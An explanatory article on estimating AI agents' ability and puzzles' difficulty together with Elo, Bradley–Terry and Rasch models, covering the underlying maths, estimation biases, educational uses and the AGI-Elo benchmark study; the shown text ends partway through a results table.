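# Rating AI agents and puzzles against each other to infer difficulty

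## What the proposal is and which problem it answers

Rating AI agents and puzzles against each other is a way to estimate the agents' ability and the puzzles' difficulty together, from a record of who solved what. An agent is an AI system or a human who attempts puzzles. A puzzle is any task with a checkable outcome, such as a competition problem with a known answer or a software bug with a test that shows whether the repair works. Each attempt counts as a match: the agent wins if it solves the puzzle, and otherwise the puzzle wins. A calculation like the one chess federations use then gives every agent and puzzle a numerical rating on a common scale. An agent gets a high rating by solving puzzles that most other agents fail to solve, and a puzzle gets a high rating when agents that solve most other puzzles fail to solve it.

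The agents' ratings depend on the puzzles' ratings, and vice versa. Chess players' ratings depend on each other in the same circular way, which does no harm because the ratings are calculated together, as one set of numbers that fits all the results.

A reader proposed this form of the idea for AI evaluation in a 2025 comment on Adam Scholl's essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), on the forum LessWrong. Scholl was criticising the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR that ranks tasks by how long they take people. The commenter agreed that difficulty is hard to measure and loosely brainstormed some alternatives, including the length of the hint that a weak solver needs and the rating of puzzles and agents as players. The suggestion was a few sentences long and had no data behind it.

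### Why difficulty is hard to define

The commenter pointed out that nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has solved it, so any measure of difficulty has to draw on the effort the solution took. But the solver may have missed an easier route. That effort would then overstate the difficulty, and watching the same solver more closely wouldn't reveal the error.

Difficulty also depends on who is trying. Many math contest problems are easy for someone who knows the right technique and very hard for anyone else. It isn't obvious that either person's experience reflects the problem's real difficulty, or that a problem has a real difficulty at all.

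Scholl had raised a related worry in the essay itself. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. Scholl doubts that it makes sense to ask whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard, because tasks can be hard in many different ways. Shovelling a canal across Mexico takes a great deal of energy, for example, while talking a head of state out of a war is hard for other reasons. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a two-part series on capability evaluation, argues that human completion time also gets harder to measure as tasks get longer, and that it probably isn't enough to explain difficulty anyway.

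People who set and sit mathematics contests have long argued about how hard problems are. vEnhance, who blogs about olympiad problems, describes some people calling a problem easy and others accusing them of being out of touch. The blogger notes that a related question, how many people will solve a given problem on a given exam, has an objective answer.

The rating proposal is based entirely on that neighbouring question. It assumes that each agent has an ability and each puzzle a difficulty, and that nobody observes either directly. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables and infer them from the results they are meant to explain. The evaluator can therefore, in the commenter's words, “punt the problem of defining a difficulty metric”, and no panel of experts has to grade the puzzles beforehand. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, another LessWrong essay, adds a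 reason to favour such comparisons when nobody knows where the frontier of ability lies: nobody has to fix a standard in advance, and the scale can grow as stronger participants arrive.

The comment included two caveats. The method assumes that ability and difficulty are one-dimensional, so that one number per agent and one per puzzle explain the results, apart from chance. It also gives little help with puzzles far outside the set that agents have already tried with some success, because when no agent solves a puzzle, the results don't show how much too hard it is for the best agent.

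### The chance of solving a puzzle

Let R stand for the agent's rating and D for the puzzle's. The chance that the agent solves the puzzle is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

When the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and the agent's chance of solving the puzzle is one half. A puzzle with a difficulty rating of 1,700 is therefore one that an agent rated 1,700 solves half the time. As the agent's rating rises above the puzzle's, the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it.

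| Agent's lead over the puzzle (R − D) | Chance of solving | Odds of solving | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |

If the puzzle has the higher rating, the probabilities reverse, so an agent rated 200 points below a puzzle solves it 24% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool (all the agents and puzzles whose results go into one calculation) would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. The number 400 is also a convention. It comes from chess, where Arpad Elo suggested a scale on which a 200-point lead would give the stronger player an expected score of about three quarters.

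The last two columns of the table give the odds and log-odds of solving a puzzle, which the rest of the subject relies on. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a lead of 200 points, they are 0.76 divided by 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm. They are zero at an even chance, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit. In the formula above, they rise linearly with the lead, so each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, whatever the starting lead.

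An example shows why this is more useful than percentages. Suppose an easy puzzle is rated 1,500 and a hard one 1,700. A weak agent rated 1,500 solves the easy puzzle 50% of the time and the hard one 24% of the time, while a strong agent rated 1,900 solves them 91% and 76% of the time. Moving from the easy puzzle to the hard one lowers the weak agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and the strong agent's by only 15, but it divides each agent's odds of success by about 3.2. If the formula holds, one can therefore state how much harder the second puzzle is without specifying the agent.

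That is a strong condition, and the contest problem that becomes easy with the right tool would break it if the weak agent knew the tool and the strong one didn't. The difference in difficulty between the two puzzles would then not be the same size for both agents, and might even run in opposite directions. We would need data, not just the formula, to tell whether such cases are rare enough to ignore.

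The "chance" of solving a puzzle means different things for AI systems and humans. For an AI system with some randomness in its output, it can be measured directly by running the system on the same puzzle a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and counting the successes. A human can't attempt the same puzzle twice with a fresh mind, so the chance has to mean something looser, for instance the share that such a person would solve among many puzzles with the same rating. The formula works with either meaning, but a pool that includes both humans and AI systems will combine the two.

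### Elo, Bradley–Terry and Rasch

The formula is much older than AI evaluation, and several people arrived at it, or close to it, from different directions.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone came first, with his law of comparative judgment of 1927. According to *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, its central claim is that repeated pairwise contests can recover a latent scale. Thurstone was thinking of people who compare stimuli two at a time. He supposed that the impression a stimulus makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve), so that how often people place one stimulus above another can be used to work out the distance between the two.

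Two years later, in a 1929 paper, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo treated the calculation of tournament results as a problem in probability. He gave each player a positive strength and set the chance that A beats B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. He then asked which strengths would make the actual results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and statisticians now call it the Bradley–Terry model. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post that applies the model to AI tasks, illustrates it with a draw from a hat. Each player puts in some tickets of its own colour, and one ticket drawn at random decides the winner. A player with three tickets beats an opponent with one three times in four.

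The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modeled how people answer test questions in his book *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960). In the model now named after him, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Each person is matched only against questions, never against other people, and questions are never matched against each other. Agents and puzzles are paired in the same way, so the Rasch model is a closer ancestor of the proposal than chess ratings are, even though the proposal borrows its vocabulary from chess.

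Elo, a physics professor and chess master, was working on how to rate chess players in the same period. The United States Chess Federation introduced his system in 1960, the year of Rasch's book, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970.

A few lines of algebra show that these are one equation. Start from the formula for P and divide the chance of success by the chance of failure:

P / (1 − P) = 10^((R − D)/400)

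Now define the agent's strength as a = 10^(R/400) and the puzzle's strength as d = 10^(D/400). The odds become a divided by d, and the chance of solving becomes

P = a / (a + d)

This is the formula of Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, with the strengths as the numbers of tickets in the hat. To reach Rasch instead, take the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (R − D) × ln(10)/400

The factor ln(10)/400 is about 1/173.7. Divide every rating by 173.7, call the agent's result θ and the puzzle's result b, and the equation reads

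ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

which is the Rasch model. The passage from one to the other is a change of units, like the passage from miles to kilometres. One unit on Rasch's scale, which test theorists call a logit, is about 174 Elo points.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* calls Bradley–Terry the natural way to represent noisy contests and Elo an inferior one. The two use the same formula for the chance of winning, so the preference must concern either how the formula is presented or the rule chess federations use to adjust ratings after each game. "Elo" refers to both the formula and that rule, but the formula also works with ratings computed in other ways.

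The identity needs one qualification, because Elo himself began with a bell curve, as Thurstone had. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which has simpler algebra and which many chess organisations later adopted. The two curves are interchangeable for most purposes. At a gap of 160 points, the bell curve gives the stronger side 71.4% and the logistic curve 71.5%. At a gap of 800 points, however, the weaker side wins about once in 430 matches under the bell curve and about once in 101 under the logistic curve. In chess, weaker players win more often than Elo's bell curve predicts. For puzzles, the choice of curve makes almost no difference when agent and puzzle are well matched, but it changes the agent's predicted success rate about fourfold when the puzzle is rated 800 points higher.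 Evaluators also have the fewest results for deciding between the curves when the puzzle is far above the agent.

Because of the link to Rasch, anyone who rates AI agents against puzzles can draw on decades of work by test theorists. They have extended Rasch's equation into a family of statistical models called item response theory (IRT), all of which estimate ability and difficulty jointly from answers to test questions, or "items."

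AI researchers had also independently come close to the idea. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) distinguishes evaluating agents against tasks, where algorithms run on suites of datasets or environments, from evaluating agents against each other, as in Go and StarCraft. Its stated goal is to treat tasks and agents symmetrically, and one of its questions is which tasks and agents matter most. *AGI-Elo*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, uses the full arrangement described in the LessWrong comment. It rates individual test cases and the AI models or humans that attempt them in a single system, across vision, language and action, and uses the ratings to estimate how far current models are from fully mastering a task.

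## How agents and puzzles are rated in one computation

The Elo formula calculates chances from ratings. An evaluator starts with only a record of which agents solved which puzzles and has to estimate the ratings from it. There are two common ways to do this. Chess federations adjust both players' ratings after each match or event. Statisticians more often look for the one set of ratings that best fits the complete record.

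### Adjusting ratings after every match

After a match, each player's new rating is

R_new = R + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the player's chance of winning, calculated from the ratings before the match. The evaluator chooses the constant K, which limits how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose an agent rated 1,500 solves a puzzle rated 1,700, with K = 32. The agent's expected result was 0.24, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1,524. The puzzle's expected result was 0.76 and its actual result was 0, so it loses the same 24 points and falls to 1,676. If the agent had failed, it would have lost about 8 points and the puzzle would have gained the same amount.

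If the ratings are right, these changes cancel out in the long run, because the agent gains 24 points in 24% of matches and loses 8 in the other 76%. If the agent is better than its rating of 1,500, it wins more often and its rating drifts up until gains and losses balance again.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, distinguishes two ways of understanding this rule. Practitioners see a feedback rule that corrects each rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results, and they can use it without probability theory. Statisticians see a way of moving step by step towards the ratings that make the results most probable. To connect the two views, let p be the chance that the agent solves the puzzle, and measure its ability θ in logits. If the agent succeeds, the log-probability of that result is ln p, which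 rises with θ at the rate 1 − p. If the agent fails, the log-probability is ln(1 − p), which changes at the rate −p. Both rates equal the result minus the expected result, so Elo's update moves each rating in the direction that makes the latest result more probable, and moves it further where the slope is steeper.

Szczecinski shows that the two views agree exactly only for the logistic curve. With the bell curve that Elo himself used, the slope contains an extra factor that depends on the gap between the players, so the usual update only approximates a step up that slope. Szczecinski doesn't think this matters much in practice, since a step based on a single match is a rough approximation anyway.

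The choice of K matters more. One logit is about 174 Elo points, so K = 32 is a step of 0.18 logits. Szczecinski reports that steps below 0.1 logits usually work well, which would mean a K below about 17. A larger K corrects a wrong rating faster but also makes the rating fluctuate more with luck. If an agent of constant ability meets only correctly rated puzzles of its own level, its rating at K = 32 keeps fluctuating around the true value, with a standard deviation of about 53 points by a simple approximation. An initial error shrinks by roughly two thirds in 22 matches. At K = 8, the standard deviation halves to about 26 points, but the same correction takes about 87 matches.

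The ratings of players with few matches may therefore still depend on their starting values years later. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's football rankings and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, if the Bradley–Terry model is true, Elo learns the players' strengths at a rate competitive with the best known methods. Whether or not the model is true, an agent's updates add up to its final rating minus its starting rating. Dividing that total by K and by the number of matches gives the average difference between the agent's actual and expected results. For an agent that ends 300 points from where it started after 1,000 matches at K = 32, the difference is 300/32,000, which is less than one percentage point.

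*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives the general version of this argument. As long as the ratings stay bounded or grow slowly, Elo's predicted win rates are unbiased for every player who appears often enough, even if an adversary chooses the results. Shrinking K over time makes the ratings much smoother, but the bias then takes longer to disappear. The guarantee covers only each player's average, so an agent's predicted success rate could still be far too high on geometry puzzles and equally far too low on algebra puzzles.

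The order of the matches also affects the ratings under this update. Suppose an agent and a puzzle both start at 1,500 and meet twice, with one win each. If the agent wins the first match, it rises to 1,516 and the puzzle falls to 1,484. The agent is now the favourite, so losing the second match lowers its rating by 17.5 points to 1,498.5, three points below the puzzle's. If the agent loses first and wins second, it finishes three points above the puzzle. For a person who is learning, a recent win may well deserve extra weight, but for an AI system that doesn't change between attempts, the difference is noise.

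### Fitting the whole record at once

The alternative is to use all the results together as evidence. For example, two agents, A and B, and two puzzles, P and Q, might have the following record.

| | Puzzle P | Puzzle Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | solved 20 of 22 | solved 11 of 22 |
| Agent B | never tried | solved 2 of 22 |

For any proposed set of ratings, the Elo formula gives the chance of each result. Multiplying these chances gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record under the proposed ratings. (The multiplication assumes that one attempt has no influence on another, once the ratings are given.) Write p_AQ for the chance that A solves Q, and so on. Then

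L = p_AP^20 (1 − p_AP)^2 × p_AQ^11 (1 − p_AQ)^11 × p_BQ^2 (1 − p_BQ)^20

For a larger pool, let n_ij be the number of times agent i tries puzzle j, and s_ij the number of times it succeeds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln L = Σ [ s_ij ln p_ij + (n_ij − s_ij) ln(1 − p_ij) ]

Pairs that never met have n_ij = 0 and drop out, so gaps in the table cause no difficulty by themselves. Maximum likelihood means choosing the ratings that make L as large as possible. At the maximum, a small change in any one rating no longer improves the fit, so the slope of ln L with respect to each rating is zero. For agent i, this condition is

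Σ_j s_ij = Σ_j n_ij p_ij

The left side is the number of matches the agent won, and the right side is the number it should have won according to the ratings. The same equation holds for every puzzle. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) derives it for players in general, and *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sets it up for people answering test questions with many answers missing. The equation is also closely related to Elo's update. If one calculated the update for every match in the record while keeping all ratings fixed at their maximum-likelihood values, each player's updates would add up to zero.

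The equations in the example are easy to solve once A's rating is set at 1,500. A solves P 20 times for every 2 failures, and these 10-to-1 odds correspond to a lead of 400 points, so P's rating is 1,100. A and Q are even, so Q's rating is 1,500. B's odds against Q are 1 to 10, which puts B 400 points below Q, at 1,100. These ratings satisfy A's equation because they imply 20 expected successes on P and 11 on Q, which add up to A's actual total of 31.

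B and P now have the same rating, so B is predicted to solve P half the time, even though B has never tried it.

Most records don't allow such a shortcut, so a computer has to find the ratings. Zermelo's 1929 paper gave a procedure that starts from arbitrary strengths and improves them round by round, and Newman gives a variant that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. In Newman's version, a player's new strength is a fraction. Each win adds a term to the numerator, which is larger when the opponent is strong, and each loss adds a term to the denominator, which is larger when the opponent is weak. If all four players in the example start equal and A's rating is reset to 1,500 after each round, Q's rating is 1,597 after one round, 1,506 after two and within half a point of 1,500 after three.

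### What this adds to solve rates

Another agent, C, tries only P and solves it 11 times out of 22. The joint fit gives C the same rating as B, although ranking by solve rate would place C far ahead, at 50% to B's 9%. C is even with P, so its rating is 1,100, the same as P's. B's 9% came against a puzzle that is 400 points harder. Neither agent tried the other's puzzle, so the comparison relies on A, whose results on both puzzles show how far apart the puzzles are in difficulty.

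The main thing joint estimation adds to solve rates is a correction for agents facing different puzzles. This can happen, for example, when evaluators can afford to run an expensive system on only part of a collection, or when new puzzles are added after older systems have been retired.

The example's prediction for B and P is very imprecise because it combines three estimated gaps (B to Q, Q to A and A to P), each with its own error. With 22 attempts per pair, the usual approximation gives the combined gap a standard error of nearly 200 points, so a 95% interval for B's chance of solving P runs from about 10% to about 90%. With ten times as many attempts per pair, it would still run from about 33% to 67%.

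The example also doesn't test the model. It has results for three agent-puzzle pairs and three rating gaps to estimate, so the ratings would fit any numbers of successes and failures perfectly. Only B's missing attempts at P could contradict them. Suppose B tries P 22 times and solves it twice, the same as its record against Q. No set of ratings can reproduce all four results, because A found Q much harder than P, while B found them equally hard. With the best-fitting ratings (leaving C out), the expected number of solves is 18.8 for A on P, 12.2 for A on Q, 3.2 for B on P and 0.8 for B on Q.

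Even when the model fits poorly, its predicted total for each agent and each puzzle exactly matches the actual total, because the likelihood equations require it. Comparing totals therefore cannot reveal the misfit, which appears only in the results for individual agent-puzzle pairs.

### Differences and links

Setting A at 1,500 was arbitrary. Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so the results can't determine the overall level, and the evaluator has to fix it by convention. Peng and colleagues mention setting one player's value to zero or making all the values sum to zero. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that a player's strength equals its odds of beating an average player. When ratings are updated after each match, the starting ratings set the overall level. If both players use the same K, one gains as many points as the other loses, so the average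 rating doesn't change.

The same freedom means that ratings can't be compared across parts of the pool that have no matches between them. Suppose one laboratory tests its systems on algebra puzzles, another tests different systems on geometry puzzles, and no agent or puzzle appears in both sets of results. Raising all the ratings in the geometry part by 300 points, for agents and puzzles alike, would not change any prediction about matches within either part, so the data can't show which laboratory has the better systems. A few agents that tried both kinds of puzzle would link the two parts, as A links P and Q.

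Agents can be compared only through the puzzles they try. Peng and colleagues study how full the table of agents and puzzles must be when chance decides which agent tries which puzzle. They find that the share of filled cells must be on the order of ln(r)/r, where r is the number of agents and the number of puzzles is similar. With 1,000 of each, that is about 0.7% of the table, or seven puzzles per agent, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Below roughly this level, a random table is likely to leave some agents or puzzles unconnected to the rest. A sparse table can therefore be enough, at least if the true ratings don't spread too widely, which the proof also assumes. As a real example of sparse data, they cite an educational dataset with 393,656 people and 10,000 questions, in which 2.6% of the cells contain an answer.

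Besides links, the computation needs wins in both directions. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states the exact condition. However the players are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. The best-fitting ratings are then finite and unique, apart from the arbitrary level. The original example meets this condition because A and P, A and Q, and B and Q all have wins on both sides. A puzzle that no agent has solved violates it, and the puzzle's best-fitting rating is then infinite, which is called separation.

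### In a complete table, the total score decides the order

If every agent tries every puzzle the same number of times, the right side of the likelihood equation is the same function for all agents, and it rises with the agent's rating. Agents with more successes therefore have higher Rasch ratings, and agents with equal totals have equal ratings. The ratings also order puzzles by how seldom agents solved them.

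Statisticians call the total score a sufficient statistic for ability because it contains all the information the results give about an agent's rating. As Robitzsch (2021) points out in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model*, it therefore makes no difference which questions a person solved. An agent that solves the ten easiest of twenty puzzles gets the same rating as one that solves the ten hardest.

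Solving a hard puzzle earns more points than solving an easy one, but an agent that attempts both and solves only one ends with the same rating whichever it solves. For example, with K = 32, an agent rated 1,500 gains 29 points for solving a hard puzzle rated 1,900 and 3 for solving an easy one rated 1,100. It loses 3 points for failing the hard puzzle and 29 for failing the easy one. If it solves only the hard puzzle, it gains 29 and loses 29. If it solves only the easy one, it gains 3 and loses 3. It ends at 1,500 either way, provided that the evaluator calculates both updates from the starting ratings.

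*AGI-Elo* penalizes a model more for failing an easy test case than a hard one, and presents this as an advantage over metrics that treat all errors equally. It is an advantage when models are tested on different cases. However, the paper's ideal is to test every model on every case, and the Rasch model would then rank the models in the same order as their average scores.

The ratings add to a complete table a common scale for agents and puzzles and a predicted chance of success for every pair. They also space agents differently than solve rates do. On a set of equally hard puzzles, going from 50% to 60% takes about 70 rating points, while going from 89% to 99% takes over 400. Which puzzles an agent solves can affect its rank only in a richer model, where puzzles also differ in discrimination, or how sharply the chance of solving them rises with ability.

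### Uncertain ratings

A single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Mark Glickman, a statistician who works on chess ratings, saw this as the fundamental weakness of Elo's system. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), he criticizes Elo for treating all ratings as equally precise, so that a rating based on hundreds of games can change as easily as a newcomer's.

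Glickman's earlier system, Glicko, gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, which is the standard deviation of the evaluator's belief about the player's true strength. A player's rating changes more after a match if their deviation is large, because little evidence supports the current rating. The match counts for less if the opponent's deviation is large, because a result against an opponent of uncertain strength reveals less about the player.

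In the earlier example, an agent rated 1,500 solves a puzzle rated 1,700. If the agent is new, with a deviation of 350, and the puzzle has a long record and a deviation of 50, then under Glicko's formulas the agent gains about 305 points and its deviation drops to 266. The puzzle loses fewer than 7 points. Elo's update with K = 32 would move each rating by 24 points, which is arguably too little for the agent and too much for the puzzle.

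Glicko also pulls the predicted result towards one half when the opponent's rating is uncertain. In this match, that lowers the puzzle's expected result from 0.76 to 0.68. Szczecinski similarly argues that errors in Elo ratings must affect the scale used to turn them into predictions. Noise spreads the ratings further apart than the true strengths, so predictions made from the rating gaps without correcting for this will be too confident.

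In *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, Glickman (1999) designed these calculations for pools of tens of thousands of chess players whose abilities change, because repeatedly refitting the full model would have taken too much computing. The deviation grows between periods of play, since an absent player may have improved or declined. That makes sense for a human solver, but there is no reason to increase the deviation of a fixed AI system.

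*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cruder way to get error margins for Elo ratings. The evaluator draws a new list of matches at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the ratings. The evaluator does this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of each player's ratings as the error margin.

Glicko approximates Bayesian estimation, which combines match results with a prior. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about a rating before seeing any matches. The batch method can use a prior too. Newman assumes that a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has exactly the same effect on the likelihood as giving each player two invented matches against an average opponent, one won and one lost.

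If an agent solves three of four average puzzles, maximum likelihood places it 191 points above them. The prior's two invented matches change its record from 3–1 to 4–2 and reduce its lead to 120 points. For an agent that solves 300 of 400, they reduce the lead only from 191 points to 190. The prior therefore has less effect as results accumulate. It also keeps every rating finite, even for an agent that has never failed.

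With a prior, the computer will return definite ratings even for the two laboratories that share no agents or puzzles. But the comparison between them then depends entirely on the assumption that both sets of players were drawn from the same population. Starting every player at 1,500 in the Elo system relies on much the same assumption.

### A bias in joint estimation

Estimating abilities and difficulties together has a flaw that more data may not fix. Suppose a great many agents each try the same two puzzles once, and the harder puzzle is 200 points above the easier one. Only the agents that solve exactly one puzzle provide information about this gap, and 76% of them will have solved the easier one.

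Joint maximum likelihood must also rate each of these agents. An agent that solves one of the two puzzles is rated exactly halfway between them. If the estimated gap is g, the easier puzzle is g/2 below the agent and the harder one is g/2 above. To match the 76%, g/2 must be 200 points, so the estimated gap is 400, twice the true gap. Ten times as many agents would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

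This failure occurs because each new agent adds an unknown ability and only two results from which to estimate it. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) attributes this kind of failure to the number of quantities to estimate growing with the sample, a case that the standard theory of maximum likelihood doesn't cover.

Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem by never estimating the abilities. It takes each agent's total score as given and asks which puzzles made up that total. For an agent of ability θ that solves exactly one of two puzzles, with difficulties b₁ and b₂ in logits, the odds that it was the first are

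e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

An agent's total score is a sufficient statistic for its ability, so fixing the total cancels the ability out of the equation. The 76% therefore corresponds to a gap of 200 points, whatever mixture of weak and strong agents took part.

One can also correct the joint estimates afterwards. The usual correction, given by Robitzsch, multiplies the estimated difficulties by (I − 1)/I, where I is the number of puzzles. For two puzzles the factor is one half, the exact correction required in the example. It is 0.95 for 20 puzzles and 0.99 for 100. The correction shrinks all the gaps in the same proportion, so the order of the puzzles doesn't change.

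Unlike school tests, AI evaluations often have far more puzzles than test-takers, with thousands of puzzles and perhaps ten or twenty agents. The Rasch model treats agents and puzzles symmetrically, so the bias from joint estimation then appears in the gaps between agents' ratings. If two agents each tried a very large number of puzzles once, joint estimation would double the gap between them. With 20 agents, the same correction suggests an exaggeration of about 5%. An evaluator can reduce the bias by running each agent several times on each puzzle, or remove it by conditioning on how many agents solved each puzzle.

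The problem disappears if the numbers of people and questions increase together at suitable rates. *Item Response Theory* (2021) cites a 1977 result by the statistician Shelby Haberman that the joint estimates for the Rasch model then approach the true values. Peng and colleagues extend this result to tables in which most cells are empty.

A third method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that the abilities follow some distribution, often a bell curve, and averages over it. If the real distribution has a different shape, the estimated difficulties can be biased. Robitzsch found in simulations that marginal estimation with a flexible distribution did at least as well as conditional estimation. For long tests, joint estimation with a penalty on extreme abilities, which amounts to a bell-curve prior, was also very efficient. The bias in plain joint estimates is therefore a good reason to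 distrust them when the table is narrow, but joint estimation is still worth using for large tables.

### Which method suits which pool

Updating ratings after every match takes little computation and needs no stored history. Old results gradually lose their influence, which suits a puzzle website where people improve with practice and new puzzles arrive daily. However, the ratings depend on the order of the matches and, if K stays constant, never stop fluctuating.

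The ability of a released AI system with fixed weights and settings does not change over time, so its attempts at a puzzle in March and in June are equally good evidence of that ability and can be weighted equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the Bradley–Terry fit over Elo whenever the full history is available, because Bradley–Terry uses all the results at once. Most AI evaluations have this history because the evaluator saved the outcomes. If the developer updates the system, the evaluator can enter the new version as a separate agent.

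Pools that mix people with fixed AI systems are harder to rate because people's abilities change. A batch fit that gives a student's first and hundredth puzzles equal weight will misstate the student's current ability. Coulom's Whole-History Rating fits the entire record at once but lets each player's strength vary over time. In his experiments, it predicted results better than Elo and Glicko did, and it could add a new game in less than a thousandth of a second. An evaluator could adapt it to a mixed pool by letting the human ratings change over time and keeping each AI system's rating constant.

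## The view that results alone are enough

Fitting a model to the record of results gives an evaluator a rating for every puzzle but doesn't explain what makes any of them hard. On one view, no explanation is needed, because calling a puzzle hard only means saying which agents will probably fail it, and the rating already predicts that. If every possible agent had the same chance of solving one puzzle as it had of solving a second, it is difficult to see how an evaluator could use the further claim that one of them was really harder.

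This also saves a lot of work, because nobody has to pay experts to grade the puzzles or settle disputes like those olympiad contestants have about which problems are easy. *AGI-Elo* lists automatic substitutes that researchers have tried, such as the length of the input, a model's loss during training and its confidence in its answer. These tend to rely on assumptions about one kind of task or to give a different difficulty for each model. A person or a hand-written algorithm has no training loss, but researchers can record any agent's successes and failures on any task whose outcome someone can check.

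The ratings also put people and AI systems on one scale, even if they never compete with each other, as long as the puzzles they tried are linked.

Another advantage of the ratings is that they can be tested. A rating gap of 200 points implies a specific success rate, which anyone can check by running the matches, whereas an expert's label of "hard" does not. Suppose the formula gives an agent a 76% chance of solving each of 200 new puzzles. The agent should solve about 152 of them, and luck alone would typically move that total by about six. If it solves only 120, something is wrong with the ratings or the formula.

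### Chess puzzles, school exercises and game levels

Websites and teachers used such ratings well before AI researchers did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) likens its ratings of AI benchmarks to those of chess tactics puzzles, which have Elo scores like players. The free chess site Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, and updates both ratings with Glickman's Glicko-2 system. These ratings are good enough for choosing a next puzzle that the player will neither solve at a glance nor give up on, so the site doesn't need a chess master to judge how deep a combination is.

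Klinkenberg, Straatemeier and van der Maas (2011) applied the same idea in primary schools, as described in *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model for on the fly ability and difficulty estimation*. Their website, Maths Garden, updates a child's rating and an exercise's rating after every answer. In ten months, 3,648 children answered more than 3.5 million arithmetic problems, about a third of them outside school hours. The site selects exercises that a child should solve about three times in four. Under the plain Elo formula, the child's rating would be 190 points above the exercise's.

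Maths Garden scores each match on speed as well as accuracy. A quick correct answer gains the most points and a quick wrong one loses the most, which discourages guessing. As a result, an exercise that every child gets right slowly can have a higher rating than one that every child gets right quickly, even though their records of right and wrong answers would be identical.

Radek Pelánek's *Applications of the Elo rating system in adaptive educational systems* (2016) recommends the method to developers because it is simple and requires little computation. Pelánek replaces the constant K with a step that shrinks as answers accumulate, so a new exercise's rating adjusts quickly and an old one's changes little. He and his colleagues used the approach in a website for learning geography. For multiple-choice questions, they raised the minimum predicted probability of a correct answer to the chance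 of guessing correctly, since a learner who knows nothing will still pick the right country out of four a quarter of the time.

Game designers had a different worry, which also applies to AI evaluation. Rating systems built for chess, where any player can face any other, might work badly for games where players are matched only with levels. *Player Rating Systems for Balancing Human Computation Games* (Cooper, Deterding and Tsapakos, 2016) compared how well common rating systems predicted results in ordinary chess data and in chess data limited to matches between two separate groups. The predictions were no worse with the two groups. The systems also beat simple baselines on records from *Paradox*, a game whose levels are logic problems that volunteers help to solve.

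Anurag Sarkar, Seth Cooper and colleagues then ran an experiment with 294 *Paradox* players, reported in *Engagement Effects of Player Rating System-Based Matchmaking for Level Ordering in Human Computation Games* (2017). They used Glicko-2 to rate the levels. Players attempted and completed more levels when the ratings determined the order than when the order was random, but matching levels to each player did not clearly beat going from easy to hard.

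All these systems can work with less accurate ratings than an AI evaluator needs. They mostly pair a person with puzzles near that person's level, where each result is informative, and a rating that is 80 points off has little effect on which exercise comes next. An evaluator who runs every model on every question gets many lopsided matches and wants the scale to be accurate across its whole range.

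### The largest direct trial

*AGI-Elo* applied the arrangement to six public datasets, with about 1.8 million matches in all. Its researchers ran 20 agents on each of four datasets and seven on each of the two about driving. Every agent and every test case started at 1,500 with a rating deviation of 350, and Glicko's formulas updated both sides, with the matches in random order. The paper's predictions use the ordinary Elo formula, with the test case as the puzzle. (One of its equations has the sign reversed, and would make the hardest cases the easiest to solve.)

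In three datasets, an agent either solves a case or doesn't. The other three give partial credit, so the formula predicts a score between 0 and 1. In NAVSIM, for example, an agent plans a car's path through a recorded traffic scene, and the score combines collisions, staying within the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort.

| Dataset | What an agent has to do | Cases | Agents | Mean prediction error |
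|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classify a photograph | 50,000 | 20 | 0.048 |
| COCO | Find the objects in a photograph | 4,952 | 20 | 0.017 |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice question | 13,957 | 20 | 0.066 |
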